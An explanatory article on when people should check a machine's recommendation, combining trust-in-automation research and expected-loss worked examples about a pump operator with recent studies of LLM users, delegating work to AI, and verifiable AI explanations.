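# Verifying automated recommendations: when to check, when to stop, and what delay costs

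## What it means to verify a machine's recommendation

Verifying a machine's recommendation means gathering evidence on whether it is right before accepting or rejecting it. People need to do this wherever they have the final say over a system that makes mistakes, whether in a control room, on a ship's bridge, in a clinic, or at a desk with an AI assistant. Much of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers in this field have mostly approached verification by studying trust.

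When a plant's monitoring system displays a warning advising the operator to shut down a pump, she can comply, ignore the warning, or check another gauge before deciding. Shutting down a sound pump stops production unnecessarily, while running a faulty one may wreck it. Checking the gauge gives some protection against both mistakes, but it takes effort, and a faulty pump may get worse in the meantime.

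### Trust, reliance and checking

The shutdown warning is a recommendation, meaning an answer or action that a machine proposes and a person may still accept or reject. The operator is the person who makes that decision; with a consumer or office tool, "user" means the same. A check, or verification, is any act that gathers evidence on whether the recommendation is right before the operator accepts or rejects it. Looking at the second gauge is a check, and so is calling a colleague who is standing beside the pump. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* lists clinician guidance, prior knowledge and personal experience among the things that people weigh alongside an AI system's output. Of these, only asking the clinician would be a check, because knowledge and experience already shape a person's judgment before she checks anything.

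Reliance means acting on a recommendation. Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. An operator who stops a sound pump because of a warning has over-relied, while one who dismisses a correct warning and ruins the pump has under-relied. Both terms describe the outcome of the decision, not whether it was sensible at the time. That depends on what the operator could have known and whether a check would have been worthwhile.

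Trust is the operator's expectation that the machine will be right. Reliability is the share of the machine's recommendations that are right. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) describe reliability as a property of the automation and trust as a property of the human in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. A controller may rightly trust a reliable tool or rightly distrust an unreliable one, but may also trust either too much or too little.

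Trust is an expectation, while relying and checking are actions that depend on more than trust. An operator who trusts the monitoring system may still look at the gauge because the pump is expensive and the gauge is two steps away. She may also shut the pump down on the recommendation of a system she distrusts if four other alarms are sounding and she has no time to look.

### Lee and See's account of appropriate reliance

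In 1975 Thomas Sheridan proposed that trust mediates between people and automation much as it does between people. By the 1990s experimenters were measuring trust in automation in simulated plants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways that people's use of automation fails: misuse, in which they rely on it inappropriately, and disuse, in which they reject what it can do. *Trust in automation* (2004), by Lee and See, combined this work with research on trust between people, and later researchers have relied heavily on its framework. The paper gives examples of both failures. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

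Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help a person achieve her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter for verification, because an operator has no reason to check a warning if she already knows it is right or loses nothing if it is wrong.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and place it in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. A pump operator believes that the system caught the last few faults, so she trusts it, intends to follow its next warning, and does so if nothing prevents her. Lee and See name workload, the operator's awareness of the situation and her confidence in her own ability as factors that can intervene. They point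 out that an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. Earlier writers often defined trust as a willingness to act, or as the act itself. Under those definitions, a researcher who sees an operator comply must conclude that she trusts the machine, although she may have complied only because she was busy.

Two of the experiments that Lee and See review examine how people's attitudes to automation relate to their behaviour. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's complacency towards automation. In one condition, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected, as one would expect complacent people to watch less closely. It comes from a single condition, but it is a reason not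 to infer people's vigilance from their general attitude to machines. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had participants run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to another operator, although the same controller did the work. Trust predicted the handover more strongly when people knew they were dealing with a machine, so how far trust drives behaviour depends partly on whether operators think they are handing control to a machine or a person.

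Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and they distinguish several ways it can fail to match. Calibration is the overall match. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. An operator whose confidence barely changes when the system goes from excellent to mediocre has poor resolution, even if her average level of trust is about right. Specificity concerns what she trusts and when. If the system is better at detecting worn bearings than leaks, she should trust a bearing warning more than a leak warning (functional specificity). If a sensor has been drifting since Monday, she should trust both warnings less than she did last week (temporal specificity).

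Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people base trust on: performance (what the automation does, including its record), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it). A log of past warnings gives the pump operator evidence about performance. If she learns that the designers built the system for a different type of pump, that is evidence about purpose, and it can lower her trust before she has seen the system make a mistake.

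However, calibrated trust is not enough to decide what to do about a particular warning. An operator who knows exactly how often the system is right must still choose whether to stop the pump, ignore the warning or walk to the gauge. To choose, she also needs to know how bad each mistake would be and what she could learn from the gauge.

### From one warning to the next

The process begins before the warning appears, because the operator already has some expectation of the system, which may come from experience or hearsay. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. When the warning comes, the operator combines her expectation with what she can see of the pump to form a first judgment of how likely a fault is.

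The pump operator also has a sense of how sure she is. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, describe the mental processes that monitor the progress of a person's reasoning and regulate how much time and effort they spend on it. People usually experience this monitoring as a feeling of certainty or uncertainty. That feeling is probably what prompts the operator to check, but she may feel certain and be wrong.

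Suppose she checks the gauge. A normal reading makes a fault less likely, and an abnormal one makes it more likely. Either way, she revises her judgment and decides again whether to accept the recommendation, reject it, or check further. She might send someone to listen to the pump, then revise her judgment again. She can repeat these steps several times for a single warning.

An operator checking a recommendation needs a stopping rule, a condition under which she ends checking and decides. Separate lines of research suggest three. She can stop because the evidence has resolved her doubt, so another check would be unlikely to change what she does. She can also stop because the matter has lost priority and her time would do more good elsewhere, or because further delay would do too much harm, even though she still has doubts.

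Psychologists who study reasoning, such as Ackerman and Thompson, are naturally concerned with resolving doubt. Research on how people divide their time among tasks deals with priority. In *It's Time to Opt Out*, Ackerman (2026) treats time as a resource to manage and observes that students in a time-restricted test do better to spend it on questions they can expect to answer correctly. Delay cost belongs to the economics of decisions. It is whatever the operator loses because the decision comes later, including other work left waiting.

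The pump operator can't abstain the way the student can by leaving a hard test question blank, because walking away from the warning leaves the pump running, which amounts to rejecting the recommendation. An operator who is still unsure when he stops checking therefore has to choose between shutting the pump down and leaving it running, and it is sensible to base that choice on which mistake would do more harm.

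After deciding to act on a warning, a maintenance crew opens the pump and finds a cracked bearing or finds nothing. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe this stage with a model that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman devised in 1995 for trust within organisations. A person takes a risk by relying on the machine, and the outcome depends on both that risk and the machine's reliability. Her assessment of whether the outcome helped or hindered her goals is the main feedback for her future trust, which then influences her first judgment of the next warning.

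Lee and See draw a similar loop, which runs from information to belief, trust, intention and reliance, then back through the automation's display to new information. Their diagram has no separate step for checking, which matters when outcomes are hard to see. If the operator shuts the pump down and nobody opens it, she may never learn whether the warning was right. Checking the second gauge would still have given her some evidence of the system's accuracy.

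### Checking as a measure of trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so one method is to ask people about it. In a 1994 study of a simulated plant, Lee and Moray had participants rate how much they trusted a steam pump's automatic controller. Kohn and colleagues note in their review that questions asked during a task interrupt it, questions asked afterwards depend on memory, and answers do not consistently match behaviour. Experimenters therefore also record what people do. Kohn and colleagues compiled thirty measures of trust in automation from work published since 1970, nine of them behavioural. One of the nine is verification, which they define as confirming the accuracy of a teammate's actions or recommendations, where the teammate is the machine. They treat it as a sign of distrust.

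Counting checks reveals little if checking takes no effort or time. In a real plant, each check takes effort and causes a costly delay. In a laboratory, the second gauge may be one click away, so a participant can check it every time, whatever she thinks of the machine. Some experimenters therefore add an artificial penalty. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a study of a health decision aid in which each verification took 30 seconds of the participant's time. A participant who still checks under such a penalty shows that she values the information more than the time.

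If the experimenter doubles the penalty for checking, the same people will probably check less while trusting the machine exactly as much as before, so check counts from two experiments are comparable only if the penalties were similar. Checking also depends on risk and workload. Kohn and colleagues note that people rely more on themselves when risk is high, that heavy workload can push them into accepting the machine's recommendation, and that under-stimulated operators may check routinely. It is therefore debatable whether a check signals distrust at all. Whatever the attitude behind the checks, their count still measures how often people sought further evidence under a given penalty, which is useful for anyone who wants to know whether errors will get past the operator.

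### Checking before acting and monitoring afterwards

Kohn and colleagues count both double-checking a machine's advice and monitoring its performance as verification. The pump operator at the gauge is double-checking. The warning prompted a specific question, and her check ends when she accepts or rejects the shutdown. An operator who monitors continuously watches a machine that is already acting, and she must notice for herself when something needs a closer look.

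The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows what can happen when operators receive no prompt. Lee and See recount that its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew only had to leave the system alone for this to happen, without accepting any bad recommendation. Kohn and colleagues call it compliance when an operator follows a warning, and reliance when an operator does not override the automation while no alarm sounds. Reliance in the broad sense covers both, but the passive form is easier to fall into because it requires no decision. It also leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to follow or depend on a machine's output without adequately checking it against other information.

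Operators used to monitor machines with more than screens. Lee and See quote a plant operator, interviewed by Shoshana Zuboff for her 1988 study of computerised workplaces, who had judged a boiler by its sound, the colour of its fire and its smells. He was uneasy once computerised controls had taken him away from these cues. He had picked them up with almost no effort, and without them he had to make a deliberate effort to check the boiler independently.

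Whether the operator can check before the machine acts depends on how much authority its designers gave it. Kelly and colleagues reprint a ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts on its own and ignores the human. Applied to the pump, the middle levels differ sharply in what happens while the operator hesitates.

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing | Room for a check |
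|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The pump keeps running | Until the operator decides |
| 5 | Carries out the shutdown if the operator approves | The pump keeps running | Until the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then carries out the shutdown | The pump stops | Only within the veto time |
| 7 | Carries out the shutdown, then informs the operator | The pump has already stopped | None before the act; a later check can only inform a restart |

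Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of a slow check. If an operator is still checking the gauge when time runs out, a possibly faulty pump stays in service at level 5 but shuts down at level 6.

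## Deciding whether to accept, reject or check

Decision theorists would compare accepting, rejecting and checking by expected loss, the average loss each would produce if the operator faced the same situation many times.

### Choosing without a check

Suppose that 80% of the monitoring system's past warnings were right, and that nothing else about the pump suggests whether this one is right. The operator then puts the probability that this warning is right, p, at 0.8. A needless shutdown costs 100 units, mostly in lost production, where a unit could be hundreds of euros. Ignoring a right warning costs 40, because the damaged pump needs a larger repair. Both figures are what she loses beyond what she would have lost had she known the truth, so accepting a right warning and rejecting a wrong one cost nothing.

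If she accepts the warning, she has a 20% chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 20. If she rejects it, she has an 80% chance of losing 40, for an expected loss of 32. If she can't check, she should accept the warning and shut the pump down.

Accepting loses 100 × (1 − p) on average, and rejecting loses 40 × p. These are equal at a threshold of p = 100/140, or about 0.714. Below it, she should leave the pump running, even if the warning is more likely right than wrong. At p = 0.6, accepting loses 40 on average and rejecting loses 24. The threshold depends on the ratio of the losses from the two mistakes. If a needless shutdown lost 40 and ignoring a right warning lost 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.286, and she should shut the pump down for many warnings that were probably false.

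### What a check is worth

The operator can also walk to the second gauge. Its reading supports 90% of right warnings, but also 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 warnings like this one, 800 are right and 200 are wrong, so the gauge supports 720 right warnings and 40 wrong ones. If she follows the gauge every time, she shuts down a sound pump 40 times, for a loss of 4,000, and leaves a faulty one running 80 times, for a loss of 3,200. Her average loss is 7.2 per warning.

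Without the gauge her best option was to accept, with an expected loss of 20. The value of the check is therefore 12.8. If it costs 6 in effort and delay, she comes out ahead by 6.8. (In practice the price of the delay would grow with every minute she took.)

Whether the check is worth 6 depends on p, the probability she gave the warning of being right before she checked. If she follows the gauge, her expected loss is 20 − 16p, or 26 − 16p including the check itself. This is lower than the expected loss from accepting or rejecting the warning without checking when p is between about 0.46 and 0.88.

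| Probability that the warning is right | Loss from accepting | Loss from rejecting | Loss from following the gauge, including 6 for the check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 | 12 | 21.2 | Reject |
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 18 | Check |
| 0.714 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 14.6 | Check |
| 0.80 | 20 | 32 | 13.2 | Check |
| 0.95 | 5 | 38 | 10.8 | Accept |

When p is above about 0.95 or below about 0.36, even a free check has no value, because no reading could change the operator's decision. If she is 97% sure that the warning is right, for example, a reading that contradicts it lowers her estimate to about 80%, which is still above 0.714, so she shuts the pump down anyway. When p is below about 0.36, even a supporting reading leaves her estimate under 0.714, so she keeps the pump running. Just inside these limits, a reading can change her decision, but it does so too rarely, or saves too little,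 to be worth 6.

The check is most valuable at p = 0.714, where accepting and rejecting are equally costly and its value reaches 20. If it cost more than 20, it would not be worth using at any p. At p = 0.5, the check is worth only 8 because rejecting is clearly better than accepting, even though she is most uncertain there about whether the pump has a fault. A second check is likewise worth making only if it might change the decision.

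The same calculation gives the loss from trusting a warning too much or too little. Suppose the warning has an 80% chance of being right but the operator believes the chance is 90%. She accepts it without checking and loses 20 on average, when checking would have reduced her total loss to 13.2. An operator who puts the chance at only 40% also skips the check, but she rejects the warning and loses 32 on average. With these payoffs, trusting too little leads to the larger loss, although an observer would see both operators decide without looking at the gauge.

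### When higher stakes make a check worthless

A check reduces the operator's expected loss only if its result could change what she does. Suppose she has resolved to shut the pump down whatever the gauge shows. A supporting reading would lower her expected loss from 20 to about 5.3, and a contradicting one would raise it to about 66.7. The average, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is still 20. Since the check itself adds 6, checking raises her expected total loss to 26.

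Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that an AI agent acting on stored memories would never check anything if it scored each check by how much it reduced the expected loss of a fixed action, because no check would score above zero. They credit the underlying principle to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information.

In their example, an agent stored a delivery address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address would be more trouble than a mistake, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use a score based on the memory alone to decide when to check.

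Wang and colleagues prove that higher stakes justify more checking only up to a point. They hold fixed the probability that the memory is wrong, the losses from declining to act and from running a single check, and the check's accuracy, and raise only the loss from acting on a wrong memory. While that loss is low, the agent should act even if the check refutes the memory, so the check is worthless. When it is very high, the agent should decline even if the check confirms the memory, because an imperfect check leaves some chance that the memory is wrong, and a small chance of an enormous loss is worse than the fixed loss from declining. Checking can be worthwhile only when the stakes are between these extremes.

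In the upper part of the band, where an agent without a check would decline, checking is worthwhile when c < π(κ − θp⁺). Here c is the cost of the check, κ is the cost of declining, θ is the cost of acting on a wrong memory, π is the probability that the check confirms the memory, and p⁺ is the probability that a confirmed memory is wrong. The term in brackets is the expected saving from acting after a confirmation instead of declining. It shrinks as θ grows, until the condition no longer holds.

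The pump has a similar band if p stays at 0.8, the cost of ignoring a right warning at 40 and the cost of checking at 6, and only the cost of a needless shutdown varies. Below 57.5, the operator should accept the warning without checking. Between 57.5 and 570, she should check. Above 570, she should leave the pump running without looking at the gauge. Four warnings in every hundred are wrong but still get a supporting reading, and the needless shutdowns they cause would then cost too much for checking to be worthwhile without a better gauge.

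The upper limit assumes that the check is imperfect and that the cost of declining stays the same while the cost of acting wrongly rises. If a confirming result left no chance of error, and the check cost less than it saved by avoiding unnecessary refusals, checking would remain worthwhile however high the stakes. If both mistakes at the pump became ten times as expensive, the value of the check would also grow tenfold, from 12.8 to 128, while the check would still cost 6. The proof therefore applies only to decisions in which one mistake becomes much worse than the other, not to every important decision.

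Wang and colleagues also tested a program that weighs stakes in this way. In 500 simulated cases, they held the action and the remembered evidence fixed and changed only the size of the loss. The program checked in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. At high loss, it never went ahead with a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss did so in 64.2% of cases. At medium loss, both versions did so in 64.2% of cases, so the benefit appeared only when the stakes were high. Someone also has to specify how bad each outcome would be, as the pump operator does, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have to be done by hand.

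### A limited supply of effort

The pump operator considers one warning and can spend 6 on it. People who read AI-generated answers all day have to limit how much they check. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) applies this limit to a simulated reader of search results, some written by people and some by AI. The reader accepts, verifies or discards (rejects) each result, choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

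The choice depends on how far the user trusts that type of source, which changes with experience, how much is at stake, and how much effort the user has left. Zerhoudi rates the stakes from 0 to 1, with medicine at 0.95, finance at 0.85 and casual questions on a Reddit forum at 0.20. Each check uses part of an effort budget, and more of it when it is hard to tell whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The budget partly recovers after each session. If the stakes were zero everywhere, the user would accept everything, much as the pump operator would have no reason to check if neither mistake did any harm.

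When the rule selects verification but the simulated user has too little effort left, the user accepts the result. Zerhoudi means this to represent a tired person who accepts things she would rather have checked. As a policy, it could lead to large losses. At p = 0.5, the pump operator's best choice is to check, but if she can't, accepting loses 50, while rejecting loses only 20.

Zerhoudi ran 200 simulated users through 50 sessions of ten results each. The users verified 34.5% of the results. In medicine and finance, they accepted false results at a rate of 12.2%, compared with 17.1% for users who accepted everything. On the low-stakes forum questions, the rate was 17.2% for both groups, because users following the rule almost never verified results there. Users with no limit on effort verified 70.2% of results and cut the rate in medicine and finance to 5.1%.

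In Zerhoudi's study, users with limited effort did 49% as much checking as unlimited users and achieved about 41% of their improvement in high-stakes cases. The paper claims 94%, but its reported rates show that limited users reduced acceptance of false results by 4.9 percentage points and unlimited users by 12.0. The lower share of improvement suggests that the rule was not especially good at picking out the results most worth checking.

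These figures also depend heavily on the settings. Zerhoudi assumes, for example, that a verification judges a result's accuracy correctly 80% of the time. He doesn't give the utility formulas that would show exactly where the rule switches from one choice to another. All the users are simulated, so the study describes what would happen if people applied such a rule but doesn't test whether they do.

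### When the worker's best choice harms the employer

The pump calculation assumes that the person who checks a recommendation also bears all the harm from a mistake. In most workplaces, that person does all the work of checking but bears only part of the harm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system. If she delegates, she chooses how much effort to put into verifying the output. When she catches an error, she redoes the task herself.

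A detection function gives the probability that a worker catches an error at each level of effort. It starts at zero and rises with effort, but each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before. In the main worked example, the function is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and α measures the worker's skill at catching errors. At full effort, a worker with α = 0.1 catches one error in six, and a worker with α = 1 catches two in three. Unlike the gauge, this function leaves out false alarms, in which the worker mistakes a correct output for a wrong one, so checking looks somewhat better than it would in practice.

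In the same example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. A success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and a failure subtracts 6. Full checking effort subtracts 1, while doing the task by hand subtracts up to 5, depending on how efficiently she works. She can do everything by hand, delegate with checks, or delegate without checks.

The worker has no reason to mix manual work with delegation. Her gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks she delegates, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. Small differences between workers can therefore lead them to behave very differently. Delegating without checks lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss equivalent to 1.4. A worker who is poor at catching errors will do everything by hand if the burden of manual work is slightly below 1.4, and will delegate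 everything unchecked if it is slightly above.

Huang and colleagues suggest that these switches may explain why failures of oversight can appear suddenly. But this suddenness depends on assuming that each additional delegated task brings the same gain. When they add a penalty that rises with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. People who find it awkward to reorganise their whole job around an AI system would probably behave more like the workers in this second version.

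The harm to the employer doesn't depend on such a sudden switch. In the example, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. A worker with an effort cost of 2 for manual work and a skill of 0.1 at catching errors gains 0.6 by delegating without checks, because she saves 2 in effort and loses 1.4 through extra failures. The employer saves 0.6 in effort costs but loses 2.6 through the extra failures, so it ends up 2.0 worse off. The value it gets from her work falls from 6.9 to 4.9, below the example's standard of 6.4 for a qualified worker.

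She is right to skip the check on her own account, and she isn't biased or mistaken about the AI. The first bit of checking effort brings her a benefit of only about 0.6 for every 1 of burden. The employer would want her to check, because the same effort brings the employer a benefit of about 1.3 for every 0.3 of burden. But ordering her to check wouldn't be enough. Even at full effort she would catch only one error in six, and the employer would still be about 1.2 worse off than if she had done the work by hand.

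Huang and colleagues find that a better AI system or a worker who is better at checking can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker's manual work costs her only 1, she is poor at catching errors, and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The extra failures from delegating now cost her 0.7, which is less than the cost of manual work, so she delegates everything without checking. The employer's value from her work falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Better checking skills can also reduce the employer's value, though by less. If the AI's success rate stays at 65%, the same worker switches from manual work to checked delegation once her checking skill passes about 0.35. She then catches about a third of the AI's errors, which makes delegation worthwhile for her but leaves the employer slightly worse off than before.

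An employer that can observe checking could pay workers for it directly. Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 for full checking effort and find that more workers choose to delegate with checks. The reward would not be enough for the worker who gets back 0.6 for every 1 she spends, because she would still be spending 0.8 to get back 0.6. Training her to catch more errors would help, but only if it took her well past the point at which she started delegating.

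These results show that rational workers can check too little for their employer's good, but not how often they do. As an illustration, Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician from a set of diagnostic data. The clinician matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% when working with the AI, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. They estimate from these rates that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The gap between 39.5% and 36.8% is only one case out of 38, so the estimate could easily have been zero or twice as large.

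### Whether people respond to the costs

If people weigh costs as in the pump calculation, they should accept a machine's answer unchecked less often when errors cost more, and more often when checking costs more. At p = 0.8, for instance, the check is worth 12.8, so an operator should walk to the gauge if the cost is 6 but not if it is 15.

Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008), in *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs Within a Human-Decision Aid*, varied the cost of an error and the cost of verification in an experiment. Sixteen adults aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. They could agree with the aid's answer or do the task manually, which served as the check. The researchers measured reliance as the percentage of trials in which a participant agreed with the aid without doing the task manually.

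Participants relied on the aid less as errors became more costly, as the calculation predicts. But Ezer and colleagues report that participants relied on it more when verification cost less. The calculation predicts the opposite, because a lower cost of verification should encourage people to do the task themselves. As reported, this result counts against the cost account, but the wording may be a mistake, or participants may have responded to something other than the cost.

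Participants also tended to under-rely on the aid, often doing the task manually when accepting the aid's answer was the better choice. They seem to have adjusted their checking in the right direction when the penalty for errors changed, but to have checked too much overall. This fits well with Lee and See's distinction, which they drew for trust, between calibration (whether the overall level is right) and resolution (whether it responds sensibly to changes).

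Younger adults changed their behaviour more than older adults did as the costs changed. Rogers's *Progress Report Summary*, an undated account of her laboratory's research, describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the two age groups did not differ significantly in reliance itself. An average over all trials would therefore have hidden their different responses to costs. Ezer and colleagues suggest that older adults may have been less able to keep track of the changing costs, and recommend that designers consider stating the costs explicitly. That seems sensible for operators of any age, because someone who doesn't know what a needless shutdown costs can't judge whether it is worth walking over to check the gauge. The experiment had 32 participants and one simple task, so it is weak evidence about how large these effects would be in a control room.

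*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) applies the same idea to AI explanations. Researchers had often attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases or badly calibrated trust, yet explaining an AI system's answers did little to reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often they accepted wrong answers. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes an answer easier to check, and many earlier explanations may have failed because reading them was almost as much work as doing the task.

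These experiments support the idea that costs influence checking. They don't show that people do anything like the pump calculation, and Ezer and colleagues' finding of under-reliance suggests that people often don't arrive at the answer it gives. People could produce the same broad pattern by following a rule of thumb, such as taking more care when a mistake would be expensive.

### What people say about their own checking

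Laboratory tasks have set prices, but people using an AI system at home or at work have to judge for themselves what they stand to lose. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey from December 2024 and January 2025 of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 187 used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The survey used multiple-choice and open questions to ask how people deal with hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that LLMs sometimes produce.

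Of these users, 38% said they always verify the information they receive, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter described deciding based on the consequences of a possible error. One participant reported being more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they didn't know enough to judge it. The first two considerations correspond to the seriousness and probability of a mistake in the pump example. The third also makes sense, because someone who knows the subject has already checked the answer quickly and with little effort before considering looking anything up.

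Another participant reported trusting the information 100% if it was acceptable to be wrong, and 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. These percentages can't literally be estimates of how likely the information is to be right, because that likelihood doesn't fall when more depends on it. The stakes change how sure a person needs to be before acting. An operator can give the same warning a 0.8 probability of being correct on two different days and check it only on the day when a needless shutdown would spoil a large order. Researchers who ask people how much they trust a system may therefore be measuring how much those people stand to lose.

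The selective checkers' answers fit the cost account, but people can easily misreport their own habits. Some participants said they always verified LLM outputs but also admitted to accepting LLM-generated summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing the answers with objective records such as chat logs. They also cite two larger surveys that suggest people check less. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on LLM outputs without checking their accuracy. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. Differences in wording and sampling could explain much of the gap. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, and some participants lost trust in LLMs only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination.

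Even if people describe their checking habits accurately, their answers would leave most of the cost account untested. Someone who says she "always" checks hasn't said how much time she spends on each answer or how often she finds a mistake. Someone who says she checks "selectively" may not select well. If she checks only the answers that look strange, she will miss the errors that look plausible, and hallucinations are plausible by definition. To judge whether she checks at the right times, a researcher would need to know how often the answers were wrong, how much the errors harmed her, and what she did in each case. The researcher would also learn little about the quality of her checks from a stated habit, because one person may count rereading the same answer as verification while another looks up the original source.

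## Choosing a check that can expose an error

Checking an AI system's answer against its original source is much more likely to expose a false statement than rereading the answer. The pump operator's checks can differ in the same way, so before she spends 6 reading a gauge, she needs some idea whether the reading would be different if the warning were wrong.

### What makes a check informative

The gauge in the earlier calculation supports 90% of correct warnings and 20% of wrong ones. A supporting reading is therefore 4.5 times as likely when the warning is right, so it raises her odds that the warning is right from 4 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about 95%. A contradicting reading is eight times as likely when the warning is wrong, so it cuts her odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios. If a reading is equally likely whether the warning is right or wrong,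 the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing.

Suppose the second gauge takes its reading from the same sensor as the monitoring system. When that sensor drifts and triggers a false warning, the gauge displays the same false value. Because the gauge agrees with every warning, right or wrong, her estimate stays at 0.8. She shuts the pump down, as she would have done without the check, so the check has no value to her despite its cost of 6.

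An operator who kept a record of the two gauges could easily prefer the wrong one, because the gauge on the shared sensor supports all of the system's warnings, while the independent gauge supports only 76 in every 100. An accurate check of an accurate machine would often agree with it, but so would a check that repeats the machine's mistakes. To tell these apart, she has to find out where the readings come from. Reading the gauge again or adding a third display to the same sensor won't help.

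A check can also share only some of the machine's errors. Suppose the gauge has its own sensor, but both sensors sit on a loose bracket whose shaking causes half of all false warnings. The gauge supports all of those and 20% of the other false warnings, or 60% overall. If it still supports 90% of correct warnings, the value of the check falls from 12.8 to 4.8, which is less than its cost. With these figures, reading the gauge is not worthwhile once the bracket causes more than about 43% of false warnings.

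A check also has to involve less work and disruption than doing the whole job again. A crew could find out whether the warning is right by dismantling the pump, but they would have to stop it first, causing the loss the operator hoped to avoid by checking. Even a check that was never wrong would be worth only 20 to her at p = 0.8, because that is her average loss from accepting the warning.

The common kinds of check differ in how much they share with the machine.

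| Check | At the pump | Error it can expose | Error it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the machine's explanation | Reading why the system issued the warning | A visible slip in the reasoning | False data behind sound reasoning |
| Opening its sources | Looking at the sensor log that the system used | A misreading of the log | A faulty sensor |
| Consulting independent data | Reading a gauge with its own sensor | A faulty sensor or a misreading | A fault that affects both instruments |
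| Asking a second system | Running another diagnostic program | A mistake peculiar to the first program | A mistake that both programs make |
| Redoing the work | Inspecting the pump and diagnosing it from scratch | Almost any error by the machine | The operator's own mistakes |

Redoing the work usually takes the most effort, and it isn't always the most accurate option. The worker in Huang and colleagues' main example succeeds at only 75% of tasks by hand. Reading an explanation takes the least effort, which is probably why designers have relied on explanations so heavily.

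### Fok and Weld's argument about explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) examined why AI explanations had so rarely helped people spot mistakes. Like Vasconcelos and colleagues, Fok and Weld focused on checking. They argued that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze like those in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. If an AI system only reports that the maze has a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Checking takes time proportional to the path's length, whereas finding the path might mean trying every dead end. They compare the path to a certificate in computer science. Finding a solution to an NP-complete problem probably takes exponential time, but checking a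 given solution is quick. In the maze, the check can confirm that a way through exists but can't rule one out, because there may be another path even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

Most explanations in the experiments did not let people check the answer as a drawn path does. A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might show that age and previous arrests had the most influence on its prediction. This describes how the system works, but a judge can't use it to find out whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld think it makes little difference whether the description is accurate. At the pump, a message that vibration contributed most to the warning has the same limitation. A message that the east bearing has reached 95 degrees is more useful, because someone can measure the bearing's temperature.

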